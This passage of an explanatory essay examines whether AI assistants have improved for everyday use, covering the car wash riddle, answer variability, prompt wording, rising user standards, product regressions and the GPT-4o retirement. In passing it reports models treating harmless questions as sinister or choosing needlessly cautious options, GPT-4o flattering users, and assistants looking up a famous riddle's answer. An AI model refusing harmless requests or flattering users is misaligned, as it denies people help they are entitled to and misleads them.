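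People get the question wrong too. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, did about as well as the average person, but ten answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The human figure is precise but hard to interpret, because some people presumably pressed a button without reading carefully. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained volunteers who rated similar scenarios chose the sensible action about 96% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the volunteers largely agreed.

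### Answers vary from one try to the next

A model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can answer the same question correctly at noon and wrongly five minutes later. Suppose a model gets the car wash question right 99% of the time, and 10,000 people try it:

10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100 wrong answers

If 10,000 people try a prompt and 9,900 get a sensible answer, only the other 100 have a funny screenshot to post. If a later model is right 99.9% of the time but ten times as many people try the prompt, 100 of those 100,000 people still get a wrong answer. The number of screenshots can stay the same even though the failure rate has fallen by 90%.

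Wunderlich's two rounds show how little a single try reveals about a particular model. The share of right answers hardly moved, from 21% in the first round to 20% (106 of 530) in the second. But Perplexity's Sonar was right at first and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, found the same pattern under stricter conditions, running ten models through the same tasks five times with identical settings. The result switched between pass and fail at least once for 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, yet the models' overall scores barely changed.

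Even ten tries can't show precisely how often a model gets a prompt right. A model that is right 90% of the time will get ten out of ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one that is right a quarter of the time will get none out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). GPT-5.2 failed all ten of Wunderlich's tries but correctly answered "drive" in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll in which each of six models answered once. It may have been lucky, or the poll's format may have helped. In another Opper poll, GPT-5.5 chose walking and Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving, but two identical models that were each right half of the time would also disagree in half of such polls.

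Reliability also seems to improve more slowly than ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that newer AI agents have gained much more in accuracy than in consistency, and that on one of its two benchmarks reliability has barely improved. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, which is enough for a demonstration, but someone who gives it the same chore once a week for ten weeks has only a 35% chance of never seeing it fail.

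### Small changes in wording

A series of reports from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tests common advice about prompts. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each. Some prompts began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". The polite version raised the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another.

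These effects almost cancel out. The ten largest gains from "please" add up to 315 points, and the ten largest losses to 399. Spread over all 198 questions, the difference is:

(315 − 399) ÷ 198 ≈ −0.4 points

Someone who tried only one of these questions could conclude that politeness helps a great deal, or that it backfires, and repeating the question a hundred times would only make them more confident in the mistake. The pattern is not limited to GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and tested 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, but for some models up to 23% of answers switched between right and wrong.

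The car wash question is just as sensitive. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven models with downloadable weights. Driving is always correct, because the car has to be there, but six of the models preferred walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. A person who asks about a car wash five kilometers away could therefore get the right answer from a model that would fail the famous version. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings tested at 100 meters, although it was right only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test. The two tests used different methods, since Li, Zhang and colleagues read the model's preference from the probabilities it gave each answer.

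Hidden instructions can matter even more than the question. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the car wash 20 times under each of several conditions. With no other instructions, it never gave the right answer, which is to drive. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the user's car was parked in the driveway, it was right six times. When Jo instead told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it was right 17 times. With both additions and some further background, it was right every time.

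Jo then tried the same four-step instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, as described in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). By itself, the instruction produced 100 right answers out of 100. Inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a real job-interview coaching product, it produced 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo attributes the drop to lines such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it has reasoned. In one case the model recommended walking, then correctly explained why the car had to be there. This is one question and one small product, but assistants add instructions that users don't see, and a change in those instructions can look like a change in the model.

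Differences in wording and set-up also make it hard to compare tests from different dates. In May 2026, chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried a version of the question in consumer assistants, and 30 of 51 runs (59%) reached the right answer, compared with 20% in Wunderlich's test. The increase is not clear evidence of rapid progress, because chorrocks put the car wash 100 feet away, tested finished products rather than bare models, often with extended reasoning switched on, and gave Microsoft's Copilot a different prompt from the others. According to *The Carwash Test*, the project's methodology page, each run took place in a new chat and only the first answer counted. Counting only the first answer is sensible for a voice assistant that gets one chance, but harsh for a typed conversation, where the user can follow up. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed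 if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of the runs without extra instructions. That question gave the answer away, but an annoyed user might well ask it.

### Prompts that people keep because a model failed them

People tend to remember and reuse the prompts that made a model look foolish. Even if the model never changes, it will then seem to improve. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 40 prompts correctly. On a given day it fails about 20 of them, and someone saves those 20 as a test. A year later they try the test on a "new" model that is in fact identical:

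20 × 0.5 = 10 passes

Suppose someone saves 20 prompts that a model failed, although it succeeds on prompts like these about half the time. If they try the prompts on a new model that is no better, the score appears to rise from 0 to about 10 out of 20. The old model would also have scored about 10 on a second try. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also works in reverse. If the person instead saves 20 such prompts that the model answered well, an identical model will fail about 10 of them, and the person may conclude that the product has declined.

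Researchers sometimes deliberately choose questions that models get wrong. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,145 questions, each of which hides an impossible premise, such as using a lighter 50 meters underwater, among distracting numbers. They revised the questions repeatedly and kept the ones that a strong reasoning model got wrong. They then tested 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time.

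Those figures would be alarming for ordinary requests, but Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often people run into them. The test is more useful for comparing models, though a model that resembles the one used for filtering may be at a disadvantage. The car wash question was filtered in a similar way, because hardly anyone would have shared the post if the four assistants had told Kévin, the Mastodon user, to drive.

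### Right answers that don't mean much

The contamination that inflates benchmark scores can also affect a famous question, whose answer is soon all over the internet. Suppose an old model gets 20% of such trick questions right, and its successor has learned nothing except the answer to the famous one. On 100 trick questions that include the famous one, the successor's average success is:

(1 × 100% + 99 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 20.8%

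Anyone who tried only the famous question would see a rise from 20% to 100%, when the real gain was less than one point.

Developers rarely publish their training text, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has learned the car wash question this way. Leaks through live web search are easier to spot. In a poll by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose taking the car, and its explanation cited the "AI car wash test" and named models that pass it. In the online discussion *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a commenter reported that Google Search answered yes when asked whether it knew of the puzzle. Looking up a riddle before answering can be useful, but an assistant that does so may do no better on the next riddle.

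Models can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. In Wunderlich's first round, Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for a subtler version of this problem, in which a model favors the more cautious option. They wrote pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing the object to be moved from a couch to a lamp reverses the sensible choice. For the car wash, the equivalent would be a trip there to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine.

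All ten models in that test sometimes applied a condition that wasn't there. They chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials where it was unnecessary, compared with 10% for the human volunteers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on the ordinary scenarios, with essentially no errors, but ranked fourth once mistakes on the altered ones were also counted. Testing only one version of each question would not have shown this difference.

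### How many tasks it takes to notice a change

Steve Jones, who writes about databases, describes a common experience in *Today's AI* (October 2026). He used four versions of Claude Sonnet, from 4 to 5, and writes that they were "the same to me". He knows that benchmarks show improvement but has no idea how to measure it himself. He also says he picks focused tasks, watches costs and doesn't let models run freely on large jobs, so the older models may have left little room for newer ones to do better.

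Suppose that Jones's success rate rose from 90% to 95%, which would halve his failures. The number of tasks he would have to judge in each period to notice this reliably is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old success rate, p₂ is the new one, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 90% to 95%, the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.05², or about 435 tasks before the change and 435 after it.

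| Success before | Success after | Tasks needed in each period | Time per period at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 39 | Under six weeks |
| 90% | 99% | 100 | Over three months |
| 90% | 95% | 435 | Over a year |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 | Over four years |

Someone who judges one task a day would never complete the number of tasks required in the third row before the model changed again. Jones would therefore probably have the impression of no change whether or not the models had improved, so his impression isn't evidence that they hadn't. The first row shows why some people do notice. A programmer whose agent goes from finishing half of its jobs to finishing four-fifths can feel the difference within weeks.

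The formula also assumes, optimistically, that people check every answer, remember the results and judge as strictly in the second period as in the first, although their standards may rise. They can't save time by running one prompt 435 times, because that would measure the success rate on that prompt very well but reveal almost nothing about other prompts.

### What one case can prove

A single case can settle some claims. If a company promised that its assistant never made elementary mistakes about everyday life, one genuine car wash transcript would refute it. One success can also prove that a model can do something, if nobody supplied the answer and a lucky guess is unlikely. A correct choice between walking and driving is weak evidence because a random guess would be right half the time, while a working program that no earlier model could write is much stronger evidence.

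A good anecdote can also point researchers to a general weakness. After the car wash question spread, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 142 everyday scenarios with five kinds of hidden conditions and tested 14 models on them. Twelve of the models did worst on scenarios in which an object had to be at the destination, as the car does. Average accuracy was 61.5% on these scenarios and between about 82% and 93% on the other kinds. Kévin's post was poor evidence of how often assistants fail, but it pointed to a weakness that ordinary benchmarks had not made obvious.

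Personal tests can do the same for a particular kind of work, as the internal tests at Valentine's security company did in 2025.

### Judging by feel

Vibe-testing is the usual name for judging a model informally by trying one's own prompts. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of 51 people about the practice and an analysis of 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, videos and news articles. Of the respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged answers, 92% mentioned correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work.

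The 86% figure is weak evidence about the general public. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media. Of these, 94% were AI experts or other technical people, and nearly all used AI every day. People who feel strongly about a mismatch between scores and experience may also be more likely to answer such a survey. The researchers didn't ask whether the model seemed better or worse than its scores suggested, so the result doesn't show that most of these people found models disappointing.

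Itzhak and colleagues then tried to reproduce vibe-testing with software. They described four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer, and had a model rewrite programming problems as each user might phrase them. Other models compared pairs of answers from that user's point of view. With the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, in only 3% of the comparisons for the beginner. With the personalized problems, it won 77%. For the advanced programmer, its wins fell from 91% to 58%. When the problems were reworded without being personalized, GPT-5.1 won 6% for the beginner and 93% for the advanced programmer, so the rewording itself wasn't responsible for the shifts.

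These preferences came from models acting as judges, and no real beginner took part. The experiment covered only short programming tasks, so it can't show how people would choose between assistants for letters or recipes. It does show that the choice of prompts and criteria can decide which model wins. If two friends try the same new assistant and disagree about whether it is better, both may be right about their own use, but neither one's experience shows whether it is better for the other.

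### Rules for a personal test

A person who wants to know whether AI has improved for them can avoid most of these faults with some preparation.

1. Take the last 40 or so real requests from the chat history, including dull ones and ones that went well. A list of remembered failures will make any new model look good.
2. Write down what counts as success for each request before seeing any new answers. "The letter needs no more than two corrections" is better than "the letter is good".
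3. Save the exact wording and paste it unchanged into a new chat, with memory switched off. Record the date, the plan, the model's name and the effort setting.
4. Run each request at least three times and record the share of successes. A prompt that passes twice out of three tries has not become reliable.
5. Keep the requests off the internet. For a trick question, write a fresh variant and a twin with the opposite answer, such as the trip to buy a gift card.
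6. If the old model is still available, run it again on the same day. Ask someone else to remove the names and shuffle the answers before judging them.
7. Decide beforehand how large a change the test could detect. With 40 requests, a rise from 50% to 80% should show up, but a rise from 90% to 95% probably won't.

The sixth rule also saves work. Suppose that, out of every 100 requests, the new model gets right six that the old one would fail, and fails one that the old one would get right. Detecting that improvement would take about 218 requests if both models are judged on the same ones, half as many as if different requests are judged in each period. That is still too many for most people, so even a careful personal test will often be inconclusive.

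## Why do users say that a model has become worse?

Users may say that a model has become worse because the product changed, because they now judge the same answers more harshly, or because a company replaced a model they had grown used to. All three happen, and it's rarely clear from a complaint alone which one caused it. For example, Grush (July 2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that over a few weeks Claude had begun misreading requests and treating harmless questions as sinister. Grush wasn't sure why.

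### When the product changed

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Most of GPT-4's drop in accuracy at identifying prime numbers came from a change in how it followed the instruction to reason step by step, rather than from a loss of mathematical ability. The March version followed the instruction and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version skipped the reasoning and wrote about four. Without the instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version called almost every number composite, which was enough to score about 50% because half of the numbers were prime. Anyone who relied on the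 instruction would have had good reason to complain. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved.

The researchers could detect these changes because OpenAI offered both dated versions, so they could ask both the same questions. Chance explains little of the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that on another number puzzle, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between the versions, whereas asking the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for one version and 7.0% for the other. It also cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 on two occasions, two months apart. The model's name stayed the same, but its mix of harmful and helpful behavior flipped between the two tests.

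Companies can also make a product worse by accident. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three faults in the systems that run Claude. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The share of requests affected was 0.8% at first and reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change on August 29. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get poor answers throughout a conversation while another noticed nothing. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

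Users noticed these problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. The tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. At first the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, but they continued and became more frequent, so Anthropic opened an investigation in late August.

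In spring 2026 Anthropic again confirmed that users were right, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes, none of which altered the model itself:

| Change | In effect (2026) | How Anthropic found the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent |
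| Introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Users reported forgetfulness, and engineers then searched for over a week |
| Told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | April 16 to April 20 | Engineers removed the instructions line by line, and one test showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the product and later added reminders that users could raise it, but most kept the default. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Because the three changes affected different people at different times, together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anyone who tested the same models through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong, because the changes did not affect it.

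Companies tend to publish the investigations that found a fault, and nobody has published a count of those that found nothing. The published cases prove that complaints can be right, but we can't tell from them how often that happens.

Chat products also change without much notice. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used the consumer chat interfaces of Mistral, Gemini and Claude to score the same 40 presidential actions and 15 imagined reforms twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. On September 27, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its product. The visible signs were a renamed privacy mode and, a day later, a missing "Think" option. But the average length of comments on presidential actions grew from 31 to 90 characters, and the chatbot's stated confidence in its scores fell from about 4.1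 to 2.9 out of 5.

All eight of Vasilyev's measures shifted. To check whether this was chance, Vasilyev randomly split the 30 days into two groups a million times, and the random groups almost never differed as much as the real ones. Vasilyev also found a six-day change in Claude Sonnet 5 and a five-day change in Claude Opus 5 in the same daily records. Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores in the week before its successor came out, and the reason is unknown.

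These questions have no right answers, so the study can show that the chatbots changed but not that they got worse. Mistral's new version was more cautious and more consistent from one try to the next. Some users would welcome that, while others would call it evasive.

### When the judge changed

People's standards can also rise while a model stays the same. Users can't distinguish this from a change in the product through everyday use, because products, users and requests all change at once. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, comes closer to a controlled test. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two models side by side, and votes that one is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

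Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs in which both models had fixed versions, meaning either dated versions that developers present as unchanging or models that anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

Voters became harsher. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (the average share was 17.1%). Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen between those periods, and their overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If each pair's share had been equally likely to rise or fall, all fourteen shares would rise only about once in 16,000 tries, though this somewhat overstates the evidence because the same models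 and voters can appear in several pairs.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the result with a simple threshold model. Each voter has a bar, r, which is the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the voter perceives the two answers as having quality a and b, they reject both when:

max(a, b) < r

Relative judgments, such as which of two answers is better, should be more stable than absolute judgments, such as whether either answer is good enough, because absolute judgments depend on a standard the person carries in mind. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 4. If the voter's standard is 5, they pick the first answer. If their standard has risen to 7 a year later, they reject both, but would still rank the first above the second if asked.

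The votes from 2024, which make up 92% of the total, fit this prediction. The stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that favored one answer, with no trend over the year, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. If voters had simply become careless, they would have picked the stronger model less often. The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, but the site then had few votes on a small set of early models.

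Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that one from the August 2024 comparisons would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all votes on the site, people rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Similarly, many everyday users report that better models have changed little for them.

### Could something else explain the harsher votes?

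A steady ranking can't rule out that both answers in a pair got worse together, perhaps because people asked harder questions or because the site changed how it ran the models. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes:

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Same, adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversation | 1.57 |
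| Easy English requests with a single message | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Downloadable models only | 2.12 |
| Within periods when the voting page did not change | 1.03 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

There is fairly strong evidence that changes to the voting page did not cause jumps in the share of "both are bad" votes. Programmers changed the page's code 56 times during the study, and the share jumped no more at the major changes than at comparison dates.

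The evidence on requests is weaker. The public records contain labels for each request, such as its language and difficulty, but not its text. Together, the labels explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so adjusting for them removes only the part of the change they capture. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculate that, on a standard assumption, unrecorded features of the requests would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to erase the trend. On more generous assumptions about how much the unrecorded features could explain, the trend shrinks to about one point a month, and it disappears only if those assumptions are extreme.

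Individual voters became harsher over time, so the change also isn't just due to different people joining the site. Newcomers became harsher too. By August 2024, a newcomer's first vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023. Newcomers probably brought their standards with them, perhaps from using other assistants. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise slowly.

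### Removing the drift with other models' scores

Of the 18 unchanged models that were judged most often, 17 seemed to get worse on the pairs that included them. A company that followed only its own model's ratings would probably have started looking for a fault. Chen, Zheng and Zhu instead used the other models as a frozen reference. For each model, they measured how verdicts changed from month to month on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from that model's results.

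Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 22% in June. Over the same months, rejections rise by 6 points on pairs without that model. The corrected change is:

(22 − 15) − 6 = 1 point

In the real data, this reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a clear upward trend, and one had a clear downward trend. Almost all of the apparent decline was therefore shared across the models.

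The correction removes anything that affects all the models equally, including a general shift to harder requests. It can show that a particular model didn't decline, but it can't prove that people's standards rose. The evidence for rising standards comes from combining the correction with the checks on requests, the voting page and individual voters.

### What the votes leave open

Chatbot Arena attracts people who enjoy comparing AI models, and their standards may rise faster than those of someone who uses an assistant for recipes. The records identify voters by network address, so a family sharing a connection may be counted as one person, and someone who votes from several connections may be counted more than once.

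The votes also can't show whether people raised their bar or got better at finding flaws. In the threshold model, a voter who learns to check sources may lower their estimate of an answer from 6 to 4 while keeping their bar at 5. In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters, which fits either explanation. The difference matters because people who spot false claims they once missed are judging more accurately, while a higher bar may only make them harder to please.

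The researchers also didn't know which other AI systems each voter had used. Average model quality on the site rose almost linearly over time, so the data can't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months. The data end in August 2024, and it isn't safe to extend the trend to today, because another 28 months at 1.71 points a month would add an implausible 48 points to the rejection rate.

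Rising standards also can't account for all changes in opinion. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,000 Reddit posts and uses a language model to label the mood of those that mention a single model. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%. For Anthropic's models, it fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. If higher standards were the only cause, opinion of both companies should have worsened. The largest improvement came with Claude 4, when Claude Code became available to many more people. This evidence is imperfect because Reddit posters know which product they are judging and the people who post change over time, but a product can evidently improve faster than its users' standards rise.

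Expectations can also rise suddenly. After OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts complaining about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points. People had seen a demonstration of live voice and video features that they couldn't yet use, and most of the complaints weren't about the quality of the model's text.

### Losing a familiar model

On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and most users lost access to the old one. Protests spread within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. The next day, Altman announced in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. Part of the first day's disappointment came from a broken router, which Altman said was why GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model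 Lifecycles* (2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest against replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both. Some people had worked hard to learn its quirks and build prompts around them. Many resented having no choice of model. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the protest's hashtag.

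Switching from a familiar model to a better one can make someone's results worse. In Jahani and colleagues' formula, quality is 1 − k/(θs), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's prompting skill and k is the smallest worthwhile gain. As an invented example, suppose k is 0.1, the old model has θ = 0.8 and an experienced user has s = 1, which gives a quality of 0.875. The new model has θ = 1, but the user's old tricks work less well on it, so s falls to 0.6 and quality drops to about 0.83. If the user learns to prompt the new model as well as the old one, s returns to 1 and quality rises to 0.9. Complaints in the first week and praise three months later could therefore both be accurate.

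Blind comparisons from that month suggest that neither model was much better overall for conversation. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations about topics such as personal advice and venting, with unlabeled answers from both models. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. Leaving out the ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of roughly 774 conversations, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That is compatible with an even split, so the result doesn't show the clear preference that Surge AI claims. Evaluators flagged GPT-4o for excessive flattery in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5, but found GPT-5 more robotic.

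VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a public version of the blind test by an anonymous developer. A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but that sample is even weaker because people chose whether to post. The developer also told both models to write short, unformatted answers so that voters couldn't easily recognize them, which removed some of the style that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

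Neither test measured what the protesters had lost. A stranger who reads two unnamed answers has no history with either model, so a blind test removes the effects of attachment and habit as well as reputation. It can show that GPT-5 was not dramatically worse at conversation, but not that someone was wrong to miss GPT-4o.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran each of 14 scripted emotional conversations five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had a language model score the replies. The models' average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognizing a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but was slightly more likely to give advice better left to a professional. They conclude that users mistook a change in caution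 for a loss of empathy.

That conclusion goes too far. The scores were close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences to appear, and a model applying a clinical checklist may not detect the warmth that a long-time user would miss. GPT-5-mini was also not the model that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. Surge AI's human evaluators did notice a difference in tone, so the protesters were probably right that something had changed, even if "empathy" was the wrong word.

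Reactions can soften when a company responds. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the negative share of posts rose by 10.3 points around GPT-5's release and that opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1. The recovery came more from a drop in complaints than from new enthusiasm.

### Sudden and gradual complaints

The timing of a complaint offers some evidence of its cause. At the rate on Chatbot Arena, rising standards would make a person reject about one more comparison in every 58 after a month, which hardly anyone would notice. After a year, the share rejected would be about 21 percentage points higher. Rising standards could therefore plausibly explain why someone says an assistant is worse than it was last year, but they don't explain well why someone says it collapsed last week. A sudden decline is more likely to come from a fault, a new default, a replaced model, or a run of bad luck.

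Grush grew dissatisfied with Claude over a few weeks and blamed the latest models, so a change in the product is a more likely cause than a change in Grush's standards. The complaint doesn't show whether the new models were worse or only unfamiliar. Anthropic's experience suggests that such reports are worth taking seriously when many people make them at once, especially if they include specific examples that engineers can reproduce.

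## Which measurements follow the quality of everyday use, and what do they show?

Most repeated measurements of everyday AI use point to a modest improvement, but they don't all agree, and most can change for reasons other than better answers. The companies that run the assistants have the richest records, while outsiders have to put questions to the products themselves or ask people about their experience.

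### How people react in chat logs

A user's next message often shows what they thought of an answer, as with "Perfect, thanks" or "no, I asked for grams". Chatterji and colleagues had a language model look for such reactions in ChatGPT conversations and label each exchange good, bad or unknown. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

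If we leave out the unknown exchanges, the share of bad ones fell by about five percentage points:

late 2024: 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 25%

July 2025: 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20%

That is a worthwhile gain over about nine months, though a single user would hardly notice it. If users' standards rose over this period, as Chatbot Arena voters' standards did, the ratio understates how much the answers improved.

A change in what people ask can also move the ratio. Over the whole study it was more than 7 for self-expression (such as personal reflection or role play), 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. The seven-point fall in technical help's share of messages should have raised the overall ratio. But requests for images and other media rose from 2% to more than 7%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), which should have lowered it. To estimate the combined effect, assume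 that people react equally often on every topic and that 78% of the reactions on all other topics are good. The overall share of good reactions then changes by:

fewer technical requests: 0.07 × (78 − 73) ≈ +0.4 points

more media requests: 0.05 × (63 − 78) ≈ −0.8 points

Together these shifts would have lowered the share of good reactions by about 0.4 percentage points, but the share rose by about five. Meanwhile, requests for information or advice, which tend to get better reactions, grew faster than requests to produce something. This probably explains little of the rise, because even if good reactions were ten points more common for such requests, moving ten of every 100 messages into that group would add only one point.

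A larger problem is that the classifier can only label people who write again. Someone who copies a finished letter and closes the app leaves no reaction, and neither does someone who gives up. If better models get more letters right on the first attempt, many of those successes will not be counted. Unhappy users may also stop using ChatGPT, which raises the ratio among those who remain. And users can only complain about faults they notice, so an answer with the wrong tax deadline may still get a "thanks".

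*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied users' reactions in two public collections of conversations and described them as a way to understand users but a noisy signal for training models. OpenAI's researchers compared their labels with users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But they have not disclosed the instructions they gave the classifier, so outsiders can't extend the series, which ends a month before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

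### When an AI judges whether the task succeeded

Anthropic has Claude read anonymized conversations and judge whether Claude completed the task, so the measure doesn't depend on users' reactions. By this measure, the success rate for one week in November 2025 was 67% in Claude's consumer product and 49% for requests through its programming interface (Anthropic, 2026). Part of the difference may arise because people in the consumer product can correct Claude and try again, while Anthropic could examine only one request and one answer at a time from the programming interface.

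Claude succeeded in 78% of conversations about managing personal life, compared with 61% of those about software development. It also estimated that people could have done 96% of the personal tasks without help, compared with 82% of the software tasks. The benefits of everyday use can therefore be modest even when the success rate is high, since many people could have done the tasks themselves.

These are rough estimates, which Anthropic considers accurate in direction but not exact. Its researchers compared Claude's verdicts with a human's on a small set of conversations that users had sent in with feedback, and Claude matched the human better when asked a simple question than an elaborate one. Claude also can't see what happened after a conversation, such as whether the landlord fixed the boiler, and when judging, it may miss the same errors it made as an assistant.

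Anthropic (2026) repeated the measurement in February, after releasing Claude Opus 4.5 and during the week Opus 4.6 came out. According to PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, the success rate was 73.1% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 66.7% for everyone else. The overall rate must lie between those figures, so it had stayed about the same since November or risen by up to six points.

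Changes in who uses Claude make even this range hard to interpret. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertising campaign around that time, and many new people signed up. Suppose, with rounded rates, that experienced users succeed 73% of the time and newcomers 67%, and that newcomers go from 40% to 60% of conversations:

before: 0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 67 = 70.6%

after: 0.4 × 73 + 0.6 × 67 = 69.4%

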